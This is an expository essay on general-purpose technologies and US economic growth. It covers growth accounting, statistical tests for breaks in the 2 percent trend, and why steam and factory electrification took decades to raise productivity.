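# General-purpose technologies and the steady trend of economic growth

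## What is a general-purpose technology, and how is its effect on growth measured?

A general-purpose technology is a technology used across most of the economy that keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Economists took up the idea in the 1990s to connect the history of great inventions with the theory of economic growth, which they had mostly studied separately. Growth theory had usually represented technology as a single number. Yet US income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year while Americans moved from steam to electricity, from horses to engines and from filing cabinets to computers. Whether that is odd depends on how such a technology should affect growth and how economists measure that effect.

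### Which technologies count

The definition of a general-purpose technology comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's 1995 paper "General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?" Such a technology has three features: many kinds of industries use it, it keeps getting better and cheaper long after its introduction, and it makes invention worthwhile in the industries that use it. The new products from those industries then enlarge the market for the technology, which rewards further work on it.

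Electricity has all three characteristics. It was first used for lighting, streetcars and small motors, then spread to factories and homes. Engineers kept improving how it was generated and transmitted. It also made many other inventions possible, including the refrigerator, the radio and the computer. The computer has all three characteristics too, and its continued improvement is the easiest to measure. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne et al., 2026) compares a $349 graphics chip from 2007 with a $299 one from 2024 that does about fifty times as many calculations per second. The price of a given amount of computing on such chips therefore fell nearly sixtyfold in 17 years.

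Economists who accept this definition still disagree about which technologies meet it. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, call electricity and information technology perhaps the two most important so far, and some scholars would add only steam. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering among its examples. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg themselves thought that every period had a handful. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, include the three-masted sailing ship. It had few uses beyond ocean transport, but they count it because so much came to depend on ocean trade, including port cities, marine insurance and joint-stock companies.

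The economic historian Alexander Field has asked whether the category is useful, since the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably a large effect on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly any effect. Bekar and colleagues answer that a general-purpose technology must also have no close substitutes, which excludes the pen. They concede that inventions outside the category, such as the cotton gin, can matter just as much, and that the boundary is a matter of degree. The computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but nobody can name the exact year.

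In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patent data to test whether electricity, widely seen as a clear example of a general-purpose technology, was one. They counted how often patents granted between 1976 and 2002 cited US patents from the 1920s, and how many industries those citations came from. The electrical patents scored as more original than the rest when granted, but they drew fewer later citations, from a narrower range of industries, than patents in fields such as chemicals. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not stand out as a general-purpose technology, and that the broad scientific advance of the late nineteenth century was responsible for the productivity gains of the 1920s.

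This test has a serious flaw, as Kander, Enflo and Schön (2007) point out in *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology*. Once a technology is everywhere, it becomes common knowledge and inventors no longer cite it, so citation counts tend to miss the technologies that have spread furthest. A patent on a microchip does not cite the early patents on electric power, though the chip needs electricity to work. The case for electricity as a general-purpose technology is weaker on economic growth. Kander and colleagues found that electrification raised output per unit of energy in Swedish machinery and chemicals, which is a narrower effect than raising output per worker. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general productivity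 boost from the spread of electric power.

Electricity can thus meet every criterion for a general-purpose technology without producing a predictable burst of growth, so it matters whether the definition includes such a burst. Jovanovic and Rousseau include it, reserving the term for methods important enough to have a "protracted aggregate impact". Bekar and colleagues leave it out, and their example is the laser. Shops, hospitals and observatories all use lasers, which have made possible much that nothing else could do, but lasers fitted into the existing economy without visibly disrupting it. Leaving the growth effect out is better here, because including it would make it true by definition that general-purpose technologies speed up growth. It also lets us classify a technology whose growth effect is still unknown. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a study by staff of the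 US Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI appears to have all three features of a general-purpose technology, though they find its effect on aggregate productivity small so far.

### Income per person, output per hour and TFP

Income per person is the output of the whole economy, adjusted for inflation and divided by the population. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. One identity connects them:

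income per person = output per hour × hours worked per person

Income per person is output per hour times hours worked per person, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. If output per hour rises by 2 percent in a year and hours per person fall by half a percent, because people retire earlier or take longer holidays, income per person rises by about 1.5 percent. Changes in hours per person can affect income growth for a decade or two, as when large numbers of women took paid jobs, but hours cannot rise forever. Over the long run, nearly all growth has to come from output per hour.

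The US Bureau of Labor Statistics usually reports productivity for the "nonfarm business sector", which excludes government, private households and nonprofit institutions that serve households. *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the bureau's handbook of methods, explains that statisticians estimate the output of those three largely from what their workers earn, so the figures imply little or no productivity growth there, whatever actually happens. Measured productivity growth therefore tends to be higher in the business sector than in the economy as a whole, and the two rates are not directly comparable.

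Labor productivity also mixes up different causes. A worker with a bigger excavator moves more earth per hour, and so does a worker with the same excavator and a better plan for the site. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is an attempt to separate the two. It is output per unit of combined inputs, and in practice it is what remains of output growth after one has subtracted the growth of labor and capital. Robert Solow worked out the method in 1957. He began with a production function, Q = A × f(K, L), in which output Q depends on capital K, labor L and a multiplier A that stands for the state of technology. From this follows the basic equation of growth accounting:

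ΔA/A = ΔQ/Q − a × ΔK/K − (1 − a) × ΔL/L

Here ΔQ/Q is the growth rate of output, the other Δ terms are also growth rates, and *a* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The remaining share, 1 − *a*, goes to workers.

Income shares serve as weights because, under certain assumptions, they measure how strongly output responds to each input. Suppose that an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. If employers hire until the last hour of work adds just what it costs them, 1 percent more hours will add 0.6 to output, or 0.6 percent. The argument requires competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs yield twice the output, and neither condition holds exactly.

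Suppose that in one year output grows by 4 percent, capital by 5 percent and hours by 1 percent, and that 40 percent of income goes to capital. Capital contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 points of output growth and labor contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. The remaining 1.4 points are TFP growth. Labor productivity grows by 4 − 1 = 3 percent. TFP growth accounts for 1.4 points of that, and capital deepening, the growth of capital per hour, accounts for the other 0.4 × (5 − 1) = 1.6 points.

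The official accounts also include a term for labor composition, which rises when the workforce becomes more educated or experienced. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), output of the private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.6 percent and combined inputs by 1.7 percent, which left TFP growth of 0.8 percent after rounding. Output per hour in the same sector rose by 2.2 percent. More capital and a more skilled workforce accounted for well over half of that gain, and TFP growth accounted for the rest.

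TFP includes more than technology and also leaves out a good deal of it. The remainder contains better management, economies of scale, the movement of resources from weak firms to strong ones, and every error in measuring the inputs. Its size also depends on the weights given to the inputs, so with a capital share of 30 percent instead of 40, TFP growth in the example would be 1.8 percent. When a factory owner buys electric motors because motors have improved, the purchase counts as capital deepening, although the invention prompted it. The owner's spending on rearranging the factory around the motors may not be counted as investment at all. Growth accounting is a useful way to divide up growth arithmetically, but it does not identify causes.

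### Level effects, growth effects and breaks

Suppose a new technology takes 20 years to spread and eventually raises output per person by 20 percent. If the gain comes evenly, it adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, since 1.009 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 1.2. Output per person that would otherwise have grown at 2 percent a year now grows at about 2.9 percent for two decades. Then everyone who can use the technology has it, and growth drops back to 2 percent. Output stays permanently 20 percent higher than it would have been, but the technology no longer adds to growth. Economists call this a level effect. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb. Growth rose while people were installing bulbs, and the effect faded once the market was full.

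A growth effect makes growth permanently faster. If the extra 0.9 points never stopped, output would be 20 percent higher after 20 years, 44 percent higher after 40, and about two and a half times as high after a century. During the first 20 years, this case could not be distinguished, using statistics from those years, from one in which the extra growth stopped at year 20.

General-purpose technologies are supposed to raise growth for longer than light bulbs did, because each improvement in the core technology leads to more adoption and invention. Baily and colleagues describe their effects on growth as long-lasting. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organization, that past booms of this kind added 1 to 1.5 points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. Compounded, that raises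 output by about 10 to 35 percent. These gains are large, but they are level effects, meaning that output ends up higher but its growth rate does not stay higher.

A break is a lasting change in the growth rate. On a chart of income per person scaled so that constant percentage growth is a straight line, a level effect moves income to a higher line parallel to the old one, whereas a break changes the line's slope. To establish a break, one would have to see growth stay high after the technology had finished spreading, with income rising further and further above the old trend line.

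Short-run productivity growth is much less steady than the long-run trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, as if the quarter's pace had continued for a full year, which magnifies fluctuations. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The actual gain was about 0.9 percent over the quarter and 2.1 percent over the year, the latter according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The gap between the annualized and yearly figures was wider a year earlier. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2025, in the January issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), was 4.9 percent at an annual rate but 1.9 percent over the year.

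Growth estimates are also revised. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated second-quarter growth at 1.4 percent, and by November it had raised the figure to 2.1 percent. The revision amounts to less than 0.2 percent of the quarter's output, though it looks like the difference between a slump and a respectable quarter.

Annual figures are steadier, but not steady enough. Productivity in the private nonfarm business sector grew by 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025, a difference almost as large as the 0.9-point effect in the example above. Suppose that growth in a typical year is 1.5 points above or below its average, and that the years are independent. It would then take about 11 years of data to distinguish a true rise of 0.9 points from chance by the usual statistical standard. Recessions make a rise even harder to detect because they change who is working and how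 hard firms run their equipment. Syverson thinks such changes mostly explain the sharp rise and fall of measured productivity during the pandemic.

Analysts therefore prefer to compare whole business cycles. US nonfarm business productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019. If that difference lasted a decade and hours per person did not change, income per person would be 7 percent higher than otherwise. But the speedup is too small to count as a break in the trend. Productivity grew faster between 1995 and 2004, at nearly 3 percent a year, and growth was back to about 1.5 percent in the 2010s.

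## Has US growth kept to one trend through every new technology?

The idea that US growth has been steady rests largely on a chart that the Stanford economist Charles Jones has published in several versions. It plots income per person on a ratio scale, so constant percentage growth makes a straight line. In the version in *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015), income per person rises nearly 17-fold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. A line rising at 2 percent a year fits this growth closely.

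From 1929 on, the series uses figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts. For earlier years Jones used estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, then replaced them with a series by Robert Barro and José Ursúa in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023). The 2 percent line still fits, as it does in the latest version, in Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes Jones's list of what Americans invented or adopted over the period, including electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Jones concludes that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate.

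The largest departures from trend came between 1929 and 1945. Income per person fell by nearly 20 percent in the first four years of the Depression. Steady growth would have raised it by 8 percent in that time, so it ended up about a quarter below where it would otherwise have been. By 1939 it was passing its old peak. Wartime production then raised it well above trend, and it returned to trend after the war. The economy made up the ground lost in the Depression rather than just resuming 2 percent growth from a lower level.

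Outside these crises, growth has still varied a fair amount around 2 percent a year. It averaged 1.76 percent from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. Within the later period, it averaged 2.50 percent from 1950 to 1973 and 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995. Over 150 years, growth of 1.76 percent a year would multiply income about 14 times, and growth of 2.23 percent about 27 times. These averages stop in 2007, so they leave out the financial crisis and the weak decade that followed. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Jones called the constant trend "only an approximation".

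Some of the variation may come from the data. In a 1995 paper that used Maddison's figures throughout, Jones put growth from 1929 to 1987 at 1.75 percent a year. For growth from 1929 to 2007 to average 2.23 percent, income per person would then have had to grow by about 3.6 percent a year between 1987 and 2007, and it grew much more slowly than that. The two papers evidently measured the same decades differently, so a gap of half a point between two eras may not mean much.

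### Tests for a lasting change

Jones's 1995 paper *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* contains the best-known test of the trend. Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person since 1880 and extends it to forecast income in 1987. The economist knows nothing of jet aircraft or computers, and the forecast is about 5 percent higher than actual income in 1987.

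Jones then looked for a change in the growth rate. A regression of yearly growth on time showed an acceleration of 0.013 percentage points per decade, which is almost zero. The most likely year for a shift in average growth was 1933, but the shift was far from statistically significant. Average growth was a tenth of a percentage point higher from 1950 to 1987 than from 1880 to 1929. Only about a quarter of any deviation from average growth carried over to the next year, so unusual years had little influence on later ones.

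These tests could have missed a large change in growth. Jones pointed out that the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two eras runs from −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points. Yearly growth varies so much that the tests cannot rule out a doubling of the underlying rate.

The forecast is stronger evidence than that interval suggests. If every good or bad year had shifted the path of income permanently, yearly swings as large as those in Jones's data would typically have left income about 30 percent away from the forecast after 58 years, even if the underlying growth rate had never changed. The actual miss of 5 percent was therefore either luck or a sign that the economy tends to make up for its slumps.

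Economists check whether a series keeps returning to its trend by testing for a unit root, which means that shocks shift its path permanently. Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, applied the test to income in 16 rich countries, with data going back as far as 1860. When they assumed a single unbroken trend line for each country, only US income showed a significant tendency to return to it. They then let each country's line break once, in whichever year gave the strongest evidence that income returned to it. That year was 1929 for the United States, and for 13 of the other countries they traced the break to one of the world wars.

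Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (2001), in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, allowed two breaks in the trend of US income per person and found them in 1929 and 1955. Growth was 1.77 percent a year before 1929, 2.13 percent between the breaks and 1.85 percent after 1955, so the last rate was within a tenth of a point of the first. I would not put much weight on the dates, because the procedure tries every pair of years and always picks one. When they let the trend line jump up or down but not change its slope, the breaks fell in 1929 and 1940. That version also fitted the US data, which they took as a sign that the breaks changed the level of income but not its growth rate.

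*Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth* (Papell and Prodan, 2014) used more than 139 years of data to compare a single straight trend line with trends whose level or slope changes permanently. The single line had the most support for the United States and Canada. *Some Evidence on the Continuity of the Growth Process* (Ben-David and Papell, 2000) had found several breaks in the trend of every G7 country, including the United States, and a tendency for growth to rise. Papell worked on both studies, so the disagreement probably comes from their different methods. On balance, the US evidence favors one trend. But these tests mainly detect sudden changes, so they could miss the gradual bend from a technology that takes 40 years to spread.

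### How much a chart can hide

The line on this chart could look straight even if some technologies mattered a great deal. Suppose one of them raises growth from 2 to 3 percent for ten years, and then growth returns to 2 percent. Income ends up higher by a factor of (1.03/1.02)^10, or about 10 percent, so someone who would have earned $80,000 a year earns $88,000.

On a chart 10 centimeters tall that spans the 19.5-fold rise of 150 years, this gain lifts the curve by about 3 millimeters, while the Depression lowers it by about a centimeter. Fitting the trend line afterwards makes the gain even harder to see. If the boom came in the middle of the period, the fitted line would be steeper by about 0.1 percentage points, and the curve would never be more than 2 millimeters from it.

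Larger effects would be visible. An extra 1.5 points of annual growth for two decades, the top of Syverson's range for past booms, would lift the curve by a centimeter, unless slow growth before or after canceled it. A lasting change would be even easier to see. If growth had risen from 2 to 3 percent and stayed there, income would have been 63 percent above the old line after 50 years, and a rise to 2.5 percent would have put it 28 percent above. The chart is therefore good evidence against a lasting acceleration of a full point at any time up to the 1970s. It is weak evidence about changes of a few tenths of a point, and about anything that began in the past decade. It also can't show how fast income would have grown without the new technologies. Jones suspects that growth may have been slower without them.

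### Productivity came in waves

Output per hour has been much less regular than income per person. In *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014) studied 13 countries and found two waves of productivity growth. A big one followed the second industrial revolution, the period of electricity and the combustion engine, and a small one followed the spread of information technology. The big wave reached the United States first, between the world wars. They also found that US productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed in the mid-2000s, around the start and end of the computer boom.

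According to Jones's 2015 paper, growth in output per hour in US private business halved, from 3.3 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.6 percent between 1973 and 1995. Jones traced the whole slowdown to total factor productivity, since neither capital nor the skills of the workforce contributed to it. Growth in income per person slowed much less, from 2.50 to 1.82 percent a year.

Part of the gap exists because the productivity figures cover only private business. Much of the rest comes from changes in hours worked. Between 1920 and 1970, output per hour in the whole economy grew by about 2.8 percent a year, but hours per adult fell by nearly 0.4 percent a year as working weeks shortened. From 1970 to 2006, output per hour grew by only about 1.75 percent a year, but hours per adult stopped falling as more women took paid jobs. The postwar baby boomers also reached working age, raising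 the number of workers relative to the population. Jones estimated in 2023 that the rising share of people in work had added 0.2 percentage points a year to income growth since the 1950s.

So the steady growth of income per person is partly a coincidence. Americans took part of the gains as leisure in decades when output per hour grew quickly, and worked more in decades when it grew slowly. The effect of a technology is easier to see in output per hour, whose growth sped up and slowed down for decades at a time.

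Some economists doubt that TFP grows by a constant percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it rises by constant amounts instead. An index that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year grows by 2 percent at first, but by only 1 percent once it reaches 200. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared the two descriptions on US data and found strong evidence for constant amounts, even when they began by assuming that constant amounts were unlikely.

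If they are right, a falling percentage rate of TFP growth is normal, and the growth rate of income per person should eventually decline too. Income can still look exponential for a long time, because better technology also prompts firms to invest more, which makes output per hour rise faster than TFP. Philippon finds a few lasting changes in the size of the yearly gains, including one around 1930, in the interwar years when the big wave reached the United States. By this measure, the technologies of the second industrial revolution may have permanently changed the pace of progress, though the chart of income per person shows no such change.

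### Other rich countries

The United States is an exception among rich countries. Growth rates from Ben-David and colleagues' two-break study, whose data end in 1989, show that most rich countries changed pace during the twentieth century, some drastically.

| Country | Break years | Growth before the first break (% a year) | Growth between the breaks | Growth after the second break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
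| United States | 1929, 1955 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Canada | 1908, 1928 | 1.98 | 1.76 | 2.35 |
| United Kingdom | 1918, 1945 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 2.13 |
| France | 1939, 1974 | 1.29 | 3.49 | 1.86 |
| Germany | 1944, 1958 | 1.83 | 6.81 | 2.76 |
| Japan | 1944, 1973 | 1.69 | 7.68 | 3.29 |
| Average of 16 countries | | 1.32 | 3.39 | 2.39 |

Jones had seen a similar pattern in 1995 and suggested an explanation. War had destroyed factories and equipment, so each new machine added a great deal to output, and postwar growth was fast until the stock of capital had recovered. On this account, growth should then have returned to its old rate.

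Growth did slow down, but in most countries it stayed above the old rate. On average, the 16 countries grew nearly twice as fast after their second break as before their first. Japan and France had passed their prewar paths long before their booms ended, so postwar rebuilding alone cannot explain the growth. Catching up also played a part, because countries poorer than the United States could adopt machines and methods that Americans already used, and the big productivity wave reached them only after 1945. Growth from catching up should fade as the gap closes, but this can take decades, and Ben-David and colleagues concede that limited data cannot distinguish a very long catch-up from a permanent change. Papell and Prodan found lasting shifts in growth in seven members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in four Asian economies, and concluded that catching up did not explain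 them.

The US series is still more useful for studying the effect of new technology. The United States was at or near the technological frontier for most of the period, so its growth depended more on new inventions than on borrowing old ones. But it is only one country, and it escaped the destruction of both world wars. Ben-David and colleagues warn against building theories of growth on its experience alone.

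### Before 1870

The steady rate is recent. According to Jones's 2015 figures, income per person in Western Europe and the United States together only about doubled between the year 1 and 1820. Growth was about 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24 percent from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006. Income takes about 460 years to double at 0.15 percent a year, compared with 35 years at 2 percent.

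Estimates for the whole world show a similar pattern. DeLong's *The Reality of Economic Growth* estimates that world output per person grew by perhaps 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1800, about 1 percent in the nineteenth century and about 2 percent in the twentieth. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) finds that the growth of total world output has sped up significantly over the past 10,000 years, although income per person in the leading countries has grown at a constant rate for the past 150 years.

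The United States went through the acceleration too. *Notes and Comments on Long-run Historical U.S. Economic Growth* puts growth in income per person at 1.06 percent a year from 1790 to 1820, about half the later trend. The growth rate has changed permanently at least once, during the century in which steam power and factories spread. Most of that change happened before 1870, so charts that start in that year leave it out.

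## Why did steam and electricity take decades to raise productivity?

Growth in US income per person picked up during the century in which steam power spread. In Britain, though, where the steam engine came from, steam took decades to raise growth. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to British growth before 1830. Electricity took less time to raise productivity. An American manufacturer probably first ran machinery on an electric motor in 1883, and productivity in US factories surged after 1919.

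Steam was slow to raise productivity because it stayed expensive for decades. Electric motors were a practical way to run machines by the 1890s, but most of the gain came from redesigning factories around them, and few owners wanted to replace a factory that still worked.

### Steam stayed expensive

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) uses growth accounting to estimate how much steam added each year to the growth of British output per worker. It calculates the contribution from capital deepening by multiplying the growth of steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines. Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew quickly, by 3.9 percent a year, but only 0.4 percent of income went to the engines' owners. Steam therefore added about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth.

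Crafts then added the savings from cheaper power. In 1900 prices, steam power cost a textile mill about £7.90 per horsepower a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Saving £3.90 on each of Britain's 9.7 million steam horsepower came to 1.8 percent of GDP, or about 0.05 points of growth a year over the 40 years. He treated railways in much the same way, since early trains ran only on steam. The table gives the results in percentage points of annual growth in output per worker.

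| Period | Steam engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Over the 150 years, these contributions compound to about 23 percent more output per worker. About 95 percent of the gain came after 1830, and slightly more than half came from railways. In the published version of the paper, Crafts (2004) puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

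Steam was slow to raise productivity mainly because it was expensive. For a mill in a district with cheap coal, a horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £13 by 1850, £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Water power was often cheaper, and in 1830 Britain got 160,000 horsepower from steam and the same amount from water. Even in 1870, almost half of all British steam power was in mining and cotton textiles, while farms and most services hardly used any.

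Watt's engines ran on low-pressure steam. High pressure saves a great deal of coal but needs a strong boiler, and textile mills had no economical one until the early 1840s. Engineers worked much harder on high pressure after 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why it was better. For the same work, an engine from before Watt burned about 30 pounds of coal, a Watt engine 12.5, a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and an engine of the early twentieth century 2.

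Growth accounting doesn't measure how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because investors would have put their money into something else. It also leaves out spillovers, the productivity gains to firms that did not pay for the technology. Crafts thinks steam's spillovers were small before 1850. Birmingham and Manchester had already grown around canals, and inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. Spillovers may have been larger later, when smoother-running engines made bigger factories practical and steamships made trade cheaper. Counting them would increase steam's contribution and put even more of it after 1850.

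In British industry alone, the growth of steam power per worker added 0.11 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1830 and 1870, and 0.20 points between 1870 and 1910. These figures contradict the view of some historians that industry slowed after 1870 because steam's expansion had ended.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Steam gave factories a new source of power, but the power still reached the machines in the old way. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how one engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts ran from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts and belts overhead turned all day, even when few machines were in use. When a line shaft broke,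 a whole room stopped work. The holes that let belts pass between floors also let fire through, and workers in a large plant had to fill thousands of drip oilers.

The first factories to go electric replaced only the engine. A textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, got its electricity from a dam upriver and put motors in the basement, near the old engines. One of them drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The owners gained cheap power from a distance, but the inside of the mill worked as before. For a plant that used a lot of power and had no such dam, a large steam engine was still cheaper in 1891.

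In the 1890s some manufacturers began to split the shafting into short sections, each with its own motor and its own group of machines. Engineers called this group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting, or roughly 120 feet per motor. A foreman could shut down one department without stopping the rest, and a breakdown stopped only one group of machines. Builders could put workshops in separate wings, as the Keating Wheel Company did in Connecticut in 1897.

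Group drive typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, but this saving alone was a weak reason to switch. Energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so using a quarter less coal lowered the total cost by less than 1 percent.

The last step was unit drive, with a motor on each machine and no shafts. It was usually more expensive to install than group drive. Only some of the machines in a group worked hard at the same moment, so one modest motor could serve them all. With unit drive, each machine needed a motor big enough for its own heaviest load, so the total motor capacity was often five to seven times as large.

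Once each machine had its own motor, the owner could put the machines anywhere. They could stand in the order the work required, so workers no longer had to carry parts back and forth between rows. With the belts gone, overhead cranes could move heavy pieces across any part of the floor, and there was room for proper lighting. Motors also held a steadier speed than slipping belts. Without shafts to support, buildings could be lighter, and a single long story suited the flow of work. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

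Devine quotes an engineering professor at Columbia University who summarized manufacturers' reports in 1901. The manufacturers reported that electric drive raised output by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have switched even if electric drive had needed several times as much power. These reports came from firms that had chosen to convert and were pleased with the result, so the average factory probably gained less. Still, even a 5 percent gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

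### Why owners waited

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) compared computers, which had not yet visibly raised productivity, with electricity, which had spread slowly. In 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. According to Devine, the motors' share rose to 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929.

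The redesign of factories was slower than these percentages suggest, because they include motors that turned old line shafts as well as motors on individual machines. Nobody surveyed which arrangement factories used, but Devine inferred that unit drive became the most common only after the First World War, based on engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the supply of electricity. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many uses.

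David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that the largest obstacle was old factories that still worked. Suppose that an old steam-driven factory makes a product for $80 in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric factory would cut this to $65, but interest and depreciation on the new building and machines would add $25. The owner keeps the old factory, since $80 is less than $90. A competitor who needs a new factory pays the $25 for either design, and chooses the electric one because it costs $90 in total instead of $105. Every new factory can therefore be electric while hardly any old ones are replaced. One shoe factory in Maine used its line shafts, turned by an electric motor, until 1962.

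The speed of the changeover then depended on how many factories firms were building. Investment was high in the 1920s, and many firms built new plants that they could design for unit drive from the start.

Cheap electricity also came late. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own power for 64 percent of their motor capacity, so they had to buy steam engines or water turbines as well as motors. Utility power became cheaper as utilities built large steam turbines and sent alternating current over longer distances. David and Wright add that utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments, which made regional networks easier to finance. The real price of power fell substantially only after 1914 to 1917. By 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent of factory motor capacity, and small firms that could not have afforded a power plant could buy electricity.

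Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than the older direct-current ones, but their speed was hard to change, and many machines needed several speeds. This mattered less as manufacturers moved to specialized machines that did one job at nearly one speed.

Converting a factory also took skill, since a badly planned installation could miss most of the gain. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering for free. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 percent of their products for unit drive, and a 1928 textbook described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. Firms paid for much of this learning and redesign before they saw the benefit. Economists later formalized this pattern in a model called the productivity J-curve.

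### The surge of the 1920s

Output per unit of capital in US manufacturing fell by half between 1879 and 1919. It rose from 1919 to 1929, when factory output grew by 64 percent, hours worked fell by 5 percent and capital grew by only 8 percent. These numbers come from John Kendrick's 1961 study of US productivity, which most later work on the period uses.

By Kendrick's estimates, manufacturing TFP rose by 76 percent in the 1920s, or about 5.8 percent a year. David and Wright contrast this with growth of less than 1 percent a year over the previous three decades. They found that TFP growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, so a few star industries, such as cars, were not responsible for the increase. In the economist Arnold Harberger's terms, growth in the 1920s looked like yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, rather than mushrooms, which come up in odd places. The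 one group that didn't speed up was transportation equipment, where TFP had already grown exceptionally fast in the decade before.

Factories' capital per unit of output also fell in 15 of 17 industry groups, and it fell more where electric power had spread further. Electrification would be expected to have this effect because it removed heavy shafting, allowed lighter buildings and kept machines busier.

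David compared industries to estimate how much of the surge electricity explained. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to his paper, reports that he tied about half of the 5-point acceleration in manufacturing TFP growth to the growth of secondary motors. These ran on electricity that the factory generated itself, and David and Wright treat the number of these motors as a proxy for the spread of unit drive. The estimate is a correlation, and firms that installed many motors were often buying new machines and assembly lines in the same years, so those purchases probably account for some of the acceleration tied to motors.

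David and Wright also think electricity explains only part of the rise in productivity. Relative to general prices, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. They link this to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged more than a million people a year before 1914. The war blocked it, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 kept it low. Because labor was expensive, employers hired more carefully and tried to keep their workers. A stable workforce suited the new factories, where one careless worker could hold up a whole line. The United States also had a growing supply of high school graduates, whom employers valued because they could quickly learn a succession of routines.

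Britain offers a partial check, because its wages also jumped but its schools and labor market were different. Manufacturing TFP there grew by 0.6 percent a year from 1873 to 1913 and 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, a much weaker speedup than in the United States. As in the United States, factories in every group of industries used less capital per unit of output.

### How much credit electricity deserves

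Ristuccia and Solomou compared five countries and found that electrification gave no general boost to factory productivity growth. Britain, France, Germany and Japan followed much the same path in electricity use per factory worker, well behind the United States, but their productivity growth differed. Growth in factory output per worker sped up between the wars in Britain and Japan. In France it sped up in the 1920s and stalled in the 1930s. In Germany it averaged 2.1 percent a year before the First World War and 2.8 percent from 1925 to 1938, but it varied so much from year to year that the difference is not statistically significant.

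Currency crises, lost export markets and the Depression could easily have hidden a real effect in these decades. The German result in particular does not show that electricity had no effect there.

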